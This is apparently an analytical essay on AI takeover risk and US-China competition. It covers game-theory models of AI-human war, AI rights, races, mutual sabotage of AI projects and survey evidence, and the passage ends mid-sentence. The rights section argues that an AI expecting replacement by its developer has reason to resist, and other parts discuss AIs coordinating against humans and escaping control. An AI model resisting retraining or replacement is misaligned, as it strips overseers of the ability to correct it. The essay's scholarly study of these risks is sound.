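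The third difficulty concerns how a war would be fought. Schelling argued that enemies limit wars by relying on focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline, a border or the distinction between nuclear and other weapons. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side that thinks its enemy will show restraint with probability *p* expects 0.4*p* from restraint and 0.1 + 0.2*p* from total war, so it should hold back only if *p* is above one half.

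Shared conventions can give each side that much confidence. But an AI may have no cities or civilians, so it would have nothing comparable to lose if it attacked human ones. Its data centres may also be in human cities, which would make them hard to attack without killing people.

Goldstein suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, and separating civilian AIs from military ones, to create some of the missing symmetry. He also proposes better tests of AI capabilities and a cap on their growth. Some of his proposals conflict. Making AIs reason like humans would help the two sides agree on the odds, but it would also make AIs more like one another, and he wants them to be different so that they can't unite.

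His conclusion that war is relatively likely assumes that AIs have already acquired goals that conflict with ours and enough power to fight, so it isn't evidence of how likely that situation is.

### Giving AI systems rights

Salib and Goldstein propose changing the law so that humans and AIs have more to gain from peace. An AI is currently its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%. An AI that foresees this has reason to resist, and humans who foresee that resistance have more reason to shut the AI down.

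They model this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't change its choice, because it already expects to be switched off.

Giving AIs a right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose humans get 5,000 from exploiting an obedient AI, and the right lets them continue but moves 1,500 of that to the AI. The AI then gets more by obeying than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if exploiting an obedient AI produced only 3,999 in total, no division would work, because giving the AI enough to keep it from fighting would leave humans with less than 3,000. The AI would also know that humans could withdraw the right later.

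Salib and Goldstein therefore favour giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An agreement not to go to war would be worthless, since no court would remain to enforce it after one side had destroyed the other. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

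There is evidence that trade reduces conflict among people. A 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as linking it to conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who had a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that trade promotes peace, but they come from groups of humans who could hurt each other and couldn't easily replace one another's labour.

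The model is also less favourable to peace than it appears. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange counts for only 99% as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300, so no number of exchanges can reach 5,000. Each exchange would have to count for at least 99.94% as much as the one before. That may be realistic if exchanges are very frequent, but the yearly gains from trade must also be large compared with what an attack could seize.

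The paper acknowledges that mutual attack also remains an equilibrium. If trade is worth a total of *T* to each side, a player should trade only if it thinks the probability that the other will trade is above 1,000/(*T* − 4,000). This threshold is 99.9% when *T* is 5,001 and about 17% when *T* is 10,000. Rights can help by signalling that humans intend to trade, but the signal has to be very convincing if trade is only slightly better than war.

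Another worry is that AIs could use their earnings to buy weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein answer that humans could still control AIs with little power, and that rights would make no difference if AIs had overwhelming power, because "we are dead either way." Between these extremes, they expect rights to reduce the risk more often than increase it, partly because an AI with property has something to lose and so has reason to obey the law.

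That answer is weaker if an AI moves from one category to the next, because as it grows stronger, it may gain less from trading with people and risk less by attacking them. Trade could then stop protecting people when they most need protection.

Salib and Goldstein propose to slow this process by denying AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their abilities private. These restrictions make sense for human safety. But by Omohundro's argument, almost any AI would want to improve itself, so the bargain withholds one of the things an AI would value most.

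### What each side has to assume

Even if intelligent agents find deals that benefit them, we can conclude that AI will be friendly only if we also assume that it will care about people, continue to gain more by dealing with them than by displacing them, or stand to lose more than it would gain by attacking them. Pinker's point about motivation doesn't establish any of these. Comparative advantage supports the second assumption only under the conditions that Salib and Goldstein describe, and shared law supports the third only if AIs have reason to include humans in it.

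The argument for hostility also depends on assumptions. Independent goals need not conflict, and an AI with a reason to gain resources may have a better plan than seizing them. A pessimist must assume that developers will fail to give AI suitable goals and that it will become strong enough to benefit from acting against people. Cooperation among AIs makes the second assumption more plausible, because systems too weak to succeed alone might succeed together.

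Strong belief in cooperation can therefore make a person more or less worried about AI hostility, depending on which partners they expect AI to choose. Someone who expects it to choose humans will be less worried. Someone who expects AIs to choose each other will be more worried, but can still expect them to prevent a war between the United States and China, as they do in *AI 2027*. In the earlier formula for how forecasts of AI hostility and war vary together, *α* is positive for the first person and negative for the second, while *β* can be positive for both. A survey that included both kinds of people could find almost no correlation between the two forecasts, even if beliefs about cooperation strongly influenced each of them.

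## How views of AI risk combine with views of China

Prominent writers on AI hold every combination of views about AI takeover and China. Some who fear takeover want an agreement with China, while others who fear it just as much want the United States to stay ahead. Some dismiss takeover but treat China as the main danger, and a few seem worried about neither. These writers are not a random sample, so counting them can't show how often the two fears go together. Surveys are better for that, but the writers' reasoning shows why people with the same fear of AI can give opposite advice about China.

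### Fear of AI, and agreement with China

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks AI might take control from humans. At a conference in May 2023, he said that "we're all in the same boat" with this threat, so the United States and China ought to be able to cooperate against it. In a talk in Shanghai in 2025, he said that governments would not help each other with cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, where their interests conflict, but that no government wants to lose power to an AI. He also suggested that the methods for making AI benevolent may be largely separate from the methods for making it smarter. If so, rivals could share ways to make AI benevolent without revealing how to make it smarter.

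Hinton has changed his mind about stopping. In 2023 he declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause, because he thought China would carry on if America stopped. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

The Future of Life Institute, co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, organised both appeals. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark called the competition to build AGI "not an arms race but a suicide race", because he thinks both sides lose if either builds an AI that nobody can control, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He therefore expects each government to restrain its own companies out of self-interest once it understands the danger. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP), for example, does not want an AI to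 overthrow it. Diplomacy would then be needed mostly to bring in other countries.

The journalist Robert Wright reaches a similar policy from a general theory of cooperation. In *Nonzero* (2000), he argued that people have found more and more ways to gain together over history, though only where they could communicate and trust each other. He opposes a cold war with China partly because he thinks governments will have to control AI jointly. He has also argued that cutting China off from chips made in Taiwan leaves it with less to lose from a war over the island. In Fearon's terms, reducing one side's losses from war narrows the bargaining range.

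### Fear of AI, and a lead over China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that reliably controlling AI systems much smarter than people is "an unsolved technical problem". But he expected superintelligence to give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and he thought the survival of the free world would depend on America building it before China.

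He argued that both fears support the same policy. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," he wrote, because a lead of two years, unlike one of two months, leaves time to spare for safety work. He thought an early treaty would be "extremely unstable" because, if falling a few months behind could be permanent, each side would have a strong motive to cheat and little time to respond if the other did. He expected a deal to become possible later, once China could see that it was losing.

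Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes much the same case. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that stopped opposing the coalition. Tegmark wrote *The Hopium Wars* in reply.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei discussed the dangers of AI, including systems that pursue goals of their own. Quartz quotes his view that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" and that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the CCP. He argued that denying China chips for a few years would give democracies time to build AI more carefully. The Decoder also quotes him as wanting to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". His company, Anthropic, takes a similar position in *Two scenarios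 for the US and China in 2028*: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment."

By September 2026 Amodei was putting more weight on agreements. He told the UN Security Council that "no nation can manage this alone" (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). He proposed starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building ways for governments to verify each other's commitments, and then creating a global alert system. His emphasis changed more than his position, since none of these steps requires the United States to give up its lead.

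*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Amodei of ignoring the *security dilemma*, in which one state's defensive measures look aggressive to another, whose response then looks aggressive to the first. On this view, his hostility to China helps create the danger he wants to avoid. This is a real drawback of his policy, but the post doesn't show that China would slow down if America were friendlier.

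People can use the same news to argue for competing with China or for cooperating with it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Amodei told ChinaTalk that people had misunderstood R1, because the cost of AI had been falling for years. He thought the case for restricting chips was as strong as ever. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argued that R1 made international collaboration the rational response. Goldstein and Salib also think war between humans and AI is a serious risk. Much of the disagreement is about whether America could keep a lead long enough to use it.

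### Little fear of AI takeover

The investor Marc Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people "a superstitious handwave". In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he wrote that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", because it isn't alive. He thinks the greatest risk is that China achieves global dominance in AI and the West does not. He recommends the strategy he attributes to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War: "We win, they lose."

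Andreessen dismisses AI takeover because he thinks AI isn't an agent of the relevant kind, while the CCP certainly is. His reason clearly isn't that he expects intelligent agents to cooperate. Someone with his view could be as pessimistic as anyone about cooperation between rivals and still not worry about an AI takeover.

LeCun, who argues that intelligence brings no drive to dominate, is also relaxed about China. When some people took DeepSeek's success as a sign that China was overtaking America, he replied that the correct reading was "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones." Pinker doubts that AI will seek power and credits reason, trade and institutions with the long peace, so his position is close to LeCun's. But neither has claimed that a war between the United States and China can't happen.

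### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Advice about China depends on which game a writer thinks the two countries are playing. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, and only enforcement or a change in the payoffs can help. Tegmark and Hinton describe something closer to a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. With A's payoff first, it might look like this:

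| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A country that races alone gets a payoff of 3, less than the 4 it would get from mutual restraint, perhaps because it might lose control of what it builds. But a country that holds back alone gets 0. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both equilibria.

If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, A expects 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing. Holding back is therefore better only if *p* is more than two thirds. Suppose each country thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back. Holding back is then worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred to hold back and get 4. Each will also conclude that it was right to be suspicious. At 70%, holding back would be worth 2.8 and racing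 2.7, so both would hold back.

Whether the game is a stag hunt depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a country that races alone gets 5 if it keeps control of its AI and nothing if it doesn't. The next table shows how much a country must trust its rival before restraint makes sense, at different risks of losing control and with the other payoffs unchanged.

| Risk that a lone racer loses control | Lone racer's expected payoff | Chance of the other's restraint needed |
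|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | restraint never pays |
| 20% | 4 | 100% |
| 30% | 3.5 | 80% |
| 40% | 3 | 67% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 57% |

If a government puts the chance of losing control of AI below 20%, it faces a prisoner's dilemma. Above 20%, the more it fears losing control, the less it has to trust its rival before restraint makes sense. In the extreme case, which Tegmark calls a suicide race, whoever builds superintelligence is certain to lose control and ruin everybody, so neither country gains by building it even if the other is trying to.

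Andreessen and Tegmark could hold identical views of the Chinese government and still disagree about whether to race China on AI. Aschenbrenner differs from Tegmark mainly because he thinks AI safety can be solved with enough time and that a secret breakout would bring a large advantage.

The argument also has a weak point for those who want an agreement, because it depends on how large each government believes the risk to be. If Washington puts the risk at 40% and Beijing puts it at 10%, Beijing will race, and Washington, if it knows this, will race as well. Hinton's claim that everyone is in the same boat therefore helps to bring about an agreement only if both governments believe it.

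### Less time for safety

People might fear both a race with China and AI takeover because they think the first causes the second. A developer under pressure from a rival has less time to test its systems, whether or not intelligent agents tend to cooperate.

Suppose a new AI has a 40% chance of escaping control if its developer releases it immediately, and that each month of safety work reduces the risk by 2.5 percentage points, for up to 12 months. A developer that refuses to be overtaken can work on safety only for as long as its lead lasts. With a three-month lead, it can reduce the risk to 32.5%, and with a 12-month lead, to 10%. Two evenly matched rivals could also reach 10% if both agreed to wait a year.

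A long lead and an agreement are therefore two ways to gain the same extra months for safety work. The case for a lead assumes that the leader will use the time for safety, and that the rival won't respond to being shut out by cutting its own safety work to catch up. An agreement depends on each side being able to tell whether the other is waiting.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that choose how much safety to give up for speed. The risk of disaster rises with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win. It can also rise when teams know more about each other's progress. A team that doesn't know how its rivals are doing may be cautious because it might already be well ahead, but one that knows the race is close has a strong reason to give up safety for speed. Openness between Washington and Beijing could therefore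 increase the risk if it revealed how capable their systems were but not how safe.

### A motive for preventive attack

The other direct link is that AI could lead to war. If superintelligence would give one country decisive power, its rival has a motive to start a preventive war before the system is finished.

Suppose B expects to lose 100 if A builds superintelligence. Bombing A's data centres would have an 80% chance of stopping the project, but B would lose 40 from A's retaliation. B expects to gain by attacking if it thinks A's project is otherwise more than 50% likely to succeed, because 0.8 × 50% × 100 = 40. That belief could be wrong, so a government that overestimates what AI can do could start a war over a project that would have failed anyway.

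Fear of takeover strengthens this motive, because B might lose the 100 whether A's system worked or escaped control. Yudkowsky accepted this implication in a 2023 article for *Time*, arguing that countries enforcing a worldwide ban should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. His proposed treaty would apply to everyone, including the United States, but the threat behind it shows how fear of AI can make a person more willing to accept a war.

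*The Manhattan Trap*, a January 2025 paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, combines both links. Two months earlier, a US congressional commission had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI before China. Katzke and Futerman reply that the usual reason for racing is self-defeating. If superintelligence would bring decisive military power, China must expect that too, and would have reason to attack or sabotage the American project before it succeeded. They argue that a close race would also increase the risk of losing control of the AI. And if America won and kept control, whoever ran the project would have enough power to threaten democracy at home.

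They call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, and think the two countries could verify an agreement to hold back. Their argument is strong against someone who believes superintelligence is coming soon and would be decisive, but weaker against a government that wants better AI for ordinary economic and military reasons and doesn't expect a single winner. Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout also remains, because an agreement would be only as reliable as its inspections. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes the related argument that winner-takes-all thinking in Washington increases the risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan.

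If enough people believe in either link, forecasts of AI hostility and war will rise and fall together even without a shared belief about cooperation. In the earlier formula, this effect would appear in the covariance of everything else.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some writers argue that the motive for attack can be a source of stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describe a balance they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training process, and go as far as bombing data centres. Because each state knows its rivals would do this, none makes the attempt.

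The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attacker can expect to be destroyed in return. Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes the great powers' position. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear what would provoke sabotage, build data centres far from cities so that an attack on one would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough to know that nobody is seeking dominance.

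MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Suppose a state gains 100 by completing superintelligence, gets 0 if it doesn't try, and loses 20 in ruined equipment if a rival wrecks the project. It is better off trying unless the chance of sabotage is above 100/120, or about 83%. If it would instead lose 1,900 in a nuclear attack, a 5% chance would be enough to deter it. Nuclear deterrence can therefore work even when a state has considerable doubt that its rival would retaliate, but MAIM can't, because losing a superintelligence project is a small loss compared with losing cities.

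RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made a similar criticism in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They doubted that the threat was like mutual assured destruction, since it involves striking first to stop a rival rather than retaliating after an attack. They also doubted that states could reliably sabotage AI projects, or that a government would readily bomb facilities inside a nuclear-armed country.

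States would also have difficulty knowing when to act. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but a breakthrough in AI might come from a better algorithm that leaves no visible trace. Jason Ross Arnold warned in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could miss a real bid for dominance or attack over an imagined one. A government that attacks on weaker evidence will miss fewer real projects but bomb more harmless ones.

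MAIM's defenders can answer that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, so known rules are better than improvisation. That is a good argument for moving data centres and agreeing on what counts as provocation, but it doesn't make the threat of sabotage reliable enough to prevent a race.

In January 2025 Wang bought a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America had to win the AI war. Two months later he warned against a bid for dominance, and by November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he was warning about AI itself. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote in an essay quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

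### The US-China dialogue of 2026

In 2026 the US and Chinese governments began to talk about AI while continuing to compete over it. They agreed on a formal dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP (2026). They held the first session in New York in September, as part of their trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the Chinese commerce ministry's account of the session. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed at the session that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

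Trump publicly opposed doing anything about AI. On the morning of his summit with Xi Jinping on 24 September, he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. Roytburg notes that Xi, standing beside Trump hours later, said that AI should always remain under human control.

The next day the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another session due by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that Washington's refers to "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and Beijing's to AI. More importantly, Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough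 to report, or what each side would have to disclose.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese firms had been able to rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

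Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go considerably further than the two countries' similar commitment in 2024, which was about the use of nuclear weapons. But its scope is uncertain, because Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to any "major military operation" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

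Back in Washington, Trump dropped his opposition to guardrails. On 20 November he told reporters, "Problem is, it may be too super," and announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

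The incident channel could help even if neither country slows down. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the US government. A quick, believable explanation could prevent such a crisis. The channel does much less to prevent a race or a preventive attack, because those are responses to what the rival is deliberately building.

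Promises of restraint are also weak evidence in the stag hunt above, for a reason the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out. A country that intends to hold back wants its rival to hold back too, because it then gets 4 instead of 0. But a country that intends to race also wants its rival to hold back, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. Both kinds of country would make the same promise, so the promise shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of what the country will do. Inspections could change that estimate, and so could a sacrifice that a country planning to race would not make.

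Washington has not taken such a step. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military agreement would not affect the competition. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new chip restrictions to test the truce. So far, American policy looks more like Amodei's combination of a technological lead and limited agreements than the halt Tegmark wants. It also shows that two governments can cooperate on accidents while trying to win the competition.

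## Surveys and forecasts: do the two expectations go together?

Surveys can test the prediction that people who expect hostile AI also tend to expect a war between the United States and China. The most direct test would be to ask the same people whether intelligent agents tend to cooperate, how likely AI hostility is, and how likely a US-China war is. None of the surveys discussed here was designed to cover all three questions, so their evidence is indirect.

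### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the results of a tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or other global risks. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurately forecasting political and economic events a year or two ahead. Everyone first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams, partly after debating the other group.

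The institute's research director gave these typical forecasts in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The expert figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those subjects.

| Human extinction by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| **From AI** | 3% | 0.38% |
| **From nuclear war** | 0.5% | 0.07% |
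| **From natural causes, such as asteroids** | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
| **From any cause** | 6% | 1% |

The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasts were "highly correlated across topics". People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. The announcement doesn't include a correlation coefficient.

A shared belief about cooperation would produce this pattern, but the pattern is weak support for the prediction, partly because the nuclear question was about extinction. Suppose two forecasters both see a 20% chance of a great-power war and a 10% chance that such a war would lead to a massive nuclear exchange. One thinks the exchange would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the other thinks 10%. Their forecasts of nuclear extinction are 0.02% and 0.2%, even though they agree about how likely the great powers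 are to fight. If the second forecaster also thinks humanity would be less likely to survive an attack by AI, that forecaster will give higher odds of extinction from both causes, even if the two agree about cooperation.

The forecasts also varied enormously. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed the individual answers and expressed them as yearly risks. Converted back to the whole period to 2100, and leaving out forecasts of exactly zero, they look like this:

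| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction from AI** | 1 in a million | 1% | 37% |
| **Extinction from nuclear war** | 7 in a million | 0.1% | 4% |

With answers this spread out, the correlation depends on how researchers measure it. If they use percentages, a few people with very high forecasts will dominate the result. If they use orders of magnitude, going from one in a million to one in a thousand counts as much as going from one in a thousand to certainty, and they must decide how to handle the 7 AI forecasts and 10 nuclear forecasts of exactly zero. Ranking the forecasts from lowest to highest avoids these problems.

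A correlation could also come from how people write small numbers. One person may write 1% for anything that seems very unlikely, while another writes 0.0001%. Their answers will then differ on every such topic, even if both feel equally sure that none of these things will happen. The effect can be large. In a related survey of the public, discussed in the comments on the announcement, people gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds rather than percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had more experience with probabilities.

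Another possible source of correlation is the difference between the two groups, since experts gave higher forecasts than superforecasters for both AI and nuclear war. But this difference is small compared with the variation among individuals. On a scale of orders of magnitude, experts and superforecasters differed by about 0.9 on each question. The standard deviations of the individual forecasts, estimated from the percentiles above, are about 1.7 for AI and 1.1 for nuclear war. With groups of equal size, the gap between them would therefore produce a correlation of only about

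(0.45 × 0.45) / (1.7 × 1.1) = 0.11.

If the correlation was as high as the institute's wording suggests, most of it must have come from differences within the groups.

Some of those differences may come from people's social circles. According to a passage quoted in the comments, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members often discuss threats to humanity's survival. People who learn about AI and nuclear war from the same friends and books may come to fear both.

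Pessimism is also a plausible explanation, but it would have to be pessimism about threats that depend on what people and machines will do. The experts and superforecasters disagreed about those threats but gave almost identical forecasts for asteroids and other natural causes, which scientists can estimate from the long record of past events. Different beliefs about cooperation could cause that disagreement, and so could different beliefs about how well governments handle emergencies.

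### Why forecasters disagree about AI

The institute later brought together 22 people with opposite views of AI, who each spent about 50 to 100 hours on the question. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the two groups came to understand each other's arguments well, but they hardly changed their minds.

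Over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster, compared with 40% in the concerned group. If the sceptics had been relying on a belief that intelligent agents cooperate, they should have stayed optimistic about the distant future, when AI will presumably be more intelligent. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed mainly about how soon AI would become dangerous.

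The 1,000-year question included disasters caused by people misusing AI, so a sceptic could have given a high estimate while expecting AI itself to be friendly. The institute also selected these 22 people for their opposing views. Even so, the result suggests that two people can give very different forecasts of AI catastrophe this century without disagreeing much about whether intelligent agents cooperate.

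In these discussions, the concerned group said that its forecasts would change considerably depending on whether two major powers declared war by 2030 and fought for at least a year. Karger suggested that such a war might accelerate investment in AI. A belief like this can make forecasts of war and of AI catastrophe correlate across people. Suppose everyone thinks that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 35% if there is a great-power war and 25% if there isn't. Someone who puts the chance of war at 10% will then put the chance of a catastrophe at 26%, and someone who puts the chance of war at 40% will put the chance of a catastrophe at 29%.

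However, different expectations about the next few years explain little of the gap between the groups. The most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was expected to narrow the 25-percentage-point gap by only about 1 point.

Karger found more evidence for two other explanations: different expectations about the long run, and different views of the world that go beyond AI. He suggested that forecasts of separate risks might correlate because people disagree about how fragile the world is, or about how well regulators respond to new dangers.

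In the tournament, participants who worried less about AI tended to expect regulation or collective action to keep people from using dangerous systems, which is close to a belief about cooperation. Someone who trusts governments to work together in this way might also expect them to avoid a war. But a person can have this confidence in human institutions without thinking that intelligence makes agents cooperative, and could still be terrified of an AI that no institution controlled.

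Differences in how much people know about AI safety research may weaken the correlation between fear of AI and fear of a US-China war. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about this research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the field may make people worry, or worried people may choose to learn about it. Either way, familiarity with AI safety has no obvious connection with a person's view of Taiwan.

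The tournament has not yet shown whose forecasts deserve more trust. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up on 38 resolved questions, found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Experts gave an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Forecasters who have watched AI progress since 2022 may now give quite different answers, and the correlation between their AI and nuclear forecasts may also have changed.

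### What separate totals leave out

*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey that directly covered war and China. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, surveyed 447 specialists in strategy and forecasting from 72 countries in November and December 2025. More than 40% expected another world war within ten years, and 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force. On AI, 56% expected a positive effect on global affairs and 32% a negative one.

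These totals can't show whether the same people gave both gloomy answers. If exactly 40% expected a world war and 32% expected AI to have a negative effect, the share who expected both could be anything from 0% to 32%.

| Share expecting both | Share of those expecting war who are negative about AI | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −0.56 |
| 12.8% | 32% | 0 |
| 32% | 80% | 0.84 |

Every row is consistent with the published totals, so the totals don't show whether the same people hold both expectations. Comparing totals from different years doesn't show this either. The share expecting a Chinese attack on Taiwan rose five percentage points from the previous year's survey, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose three, but different people may account for the two changes.

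Finding the correlation requires a cross-tabulation, which shows how people who gave one answer replied to another question. Aylward and colleagues report several, but their discussions of war and of AI don't compare those two answers. People who expected democracy to decline further were less confident that the major powers would avoid war. Of this group, 83% expected the world as a whole to be worse off in ten years, compared with 34% of those who expected democracy to revive. Among people who gave one of those two answers about democracy, the correlation between their views of democracy and of the world as a whole is about 0.49. So the answers reflect a good deal of general pessimism, though part of this correlation is unsurprising because a decline in democracy is one way for the world to get worse.

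Even a cross-tabulation of war and AI would be hard to interpret. A person might expect AI to have a negative effect because it will eliminate jobs, spread propaganda or help to start a war, without expecting it to turn on people. The sample is also unusual. According to the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, the respondents came from the organisation's own network, about three quarters were men, and a similar share were over 50.

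The survey does show that forecasts of nuclear war are a poor substitute for forecasts of great-power war. Only 22% of respondents expected anyone to use nuclear weapons in the next ten years. Since more than 40% expected a world war, at least 18% must have expected one without nuclear weapons. Many people who fear a US-China war could therefore have given low answers to the tournament's nuclear question.

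### A question that hides pessimism

In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI and 42% would name nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. It found no link between the two answers that it considered strong enough to emphasise.

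This result is very weak evidence about the prediction, because the limit of three answers lowers the correlation. Someone who names AI has only two answers left for everything else, instead of three. Suppose a person's chance of naming nuclear weapons depends only on how many answers are left, and falls by a third when one of the three goes to AI. About 29% of people who named AI would then also name nuclear weapons, compared with 43% of everyone else. This gap of 14 percentage points could appear even if the two fears were unrelated.

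The researchers tried to correct for this. In one method, they shuffled the answers 1,000 times, keeping the number of answers each person gave, and checked whether any pair of risks appeared together more or less often in the real data than in the shuffled data. But people didn't say how likely they thought each risk was, and no correction can recover that. Someone who sees a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and someone who sees a 50% chance could both list climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so a belief that made people more afraid of everything wouldn't show up in their lists.

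The researchers recommend asking people to rate each risk instead, which would also count those who take AI seriously but don't think of it unprompted. When the polling company YouGov gave people a list of risks in 2023, about 17% chose AI. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median respondent put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%.

### Wanting cooperation and expecting it

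In an older experiment, from June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI. They asked how far people agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and how far they agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race. Before answering, some people read a nationalist argument, some read about the dangers of an arms race, some read an appeal to common humanity, and the rest read no argument.

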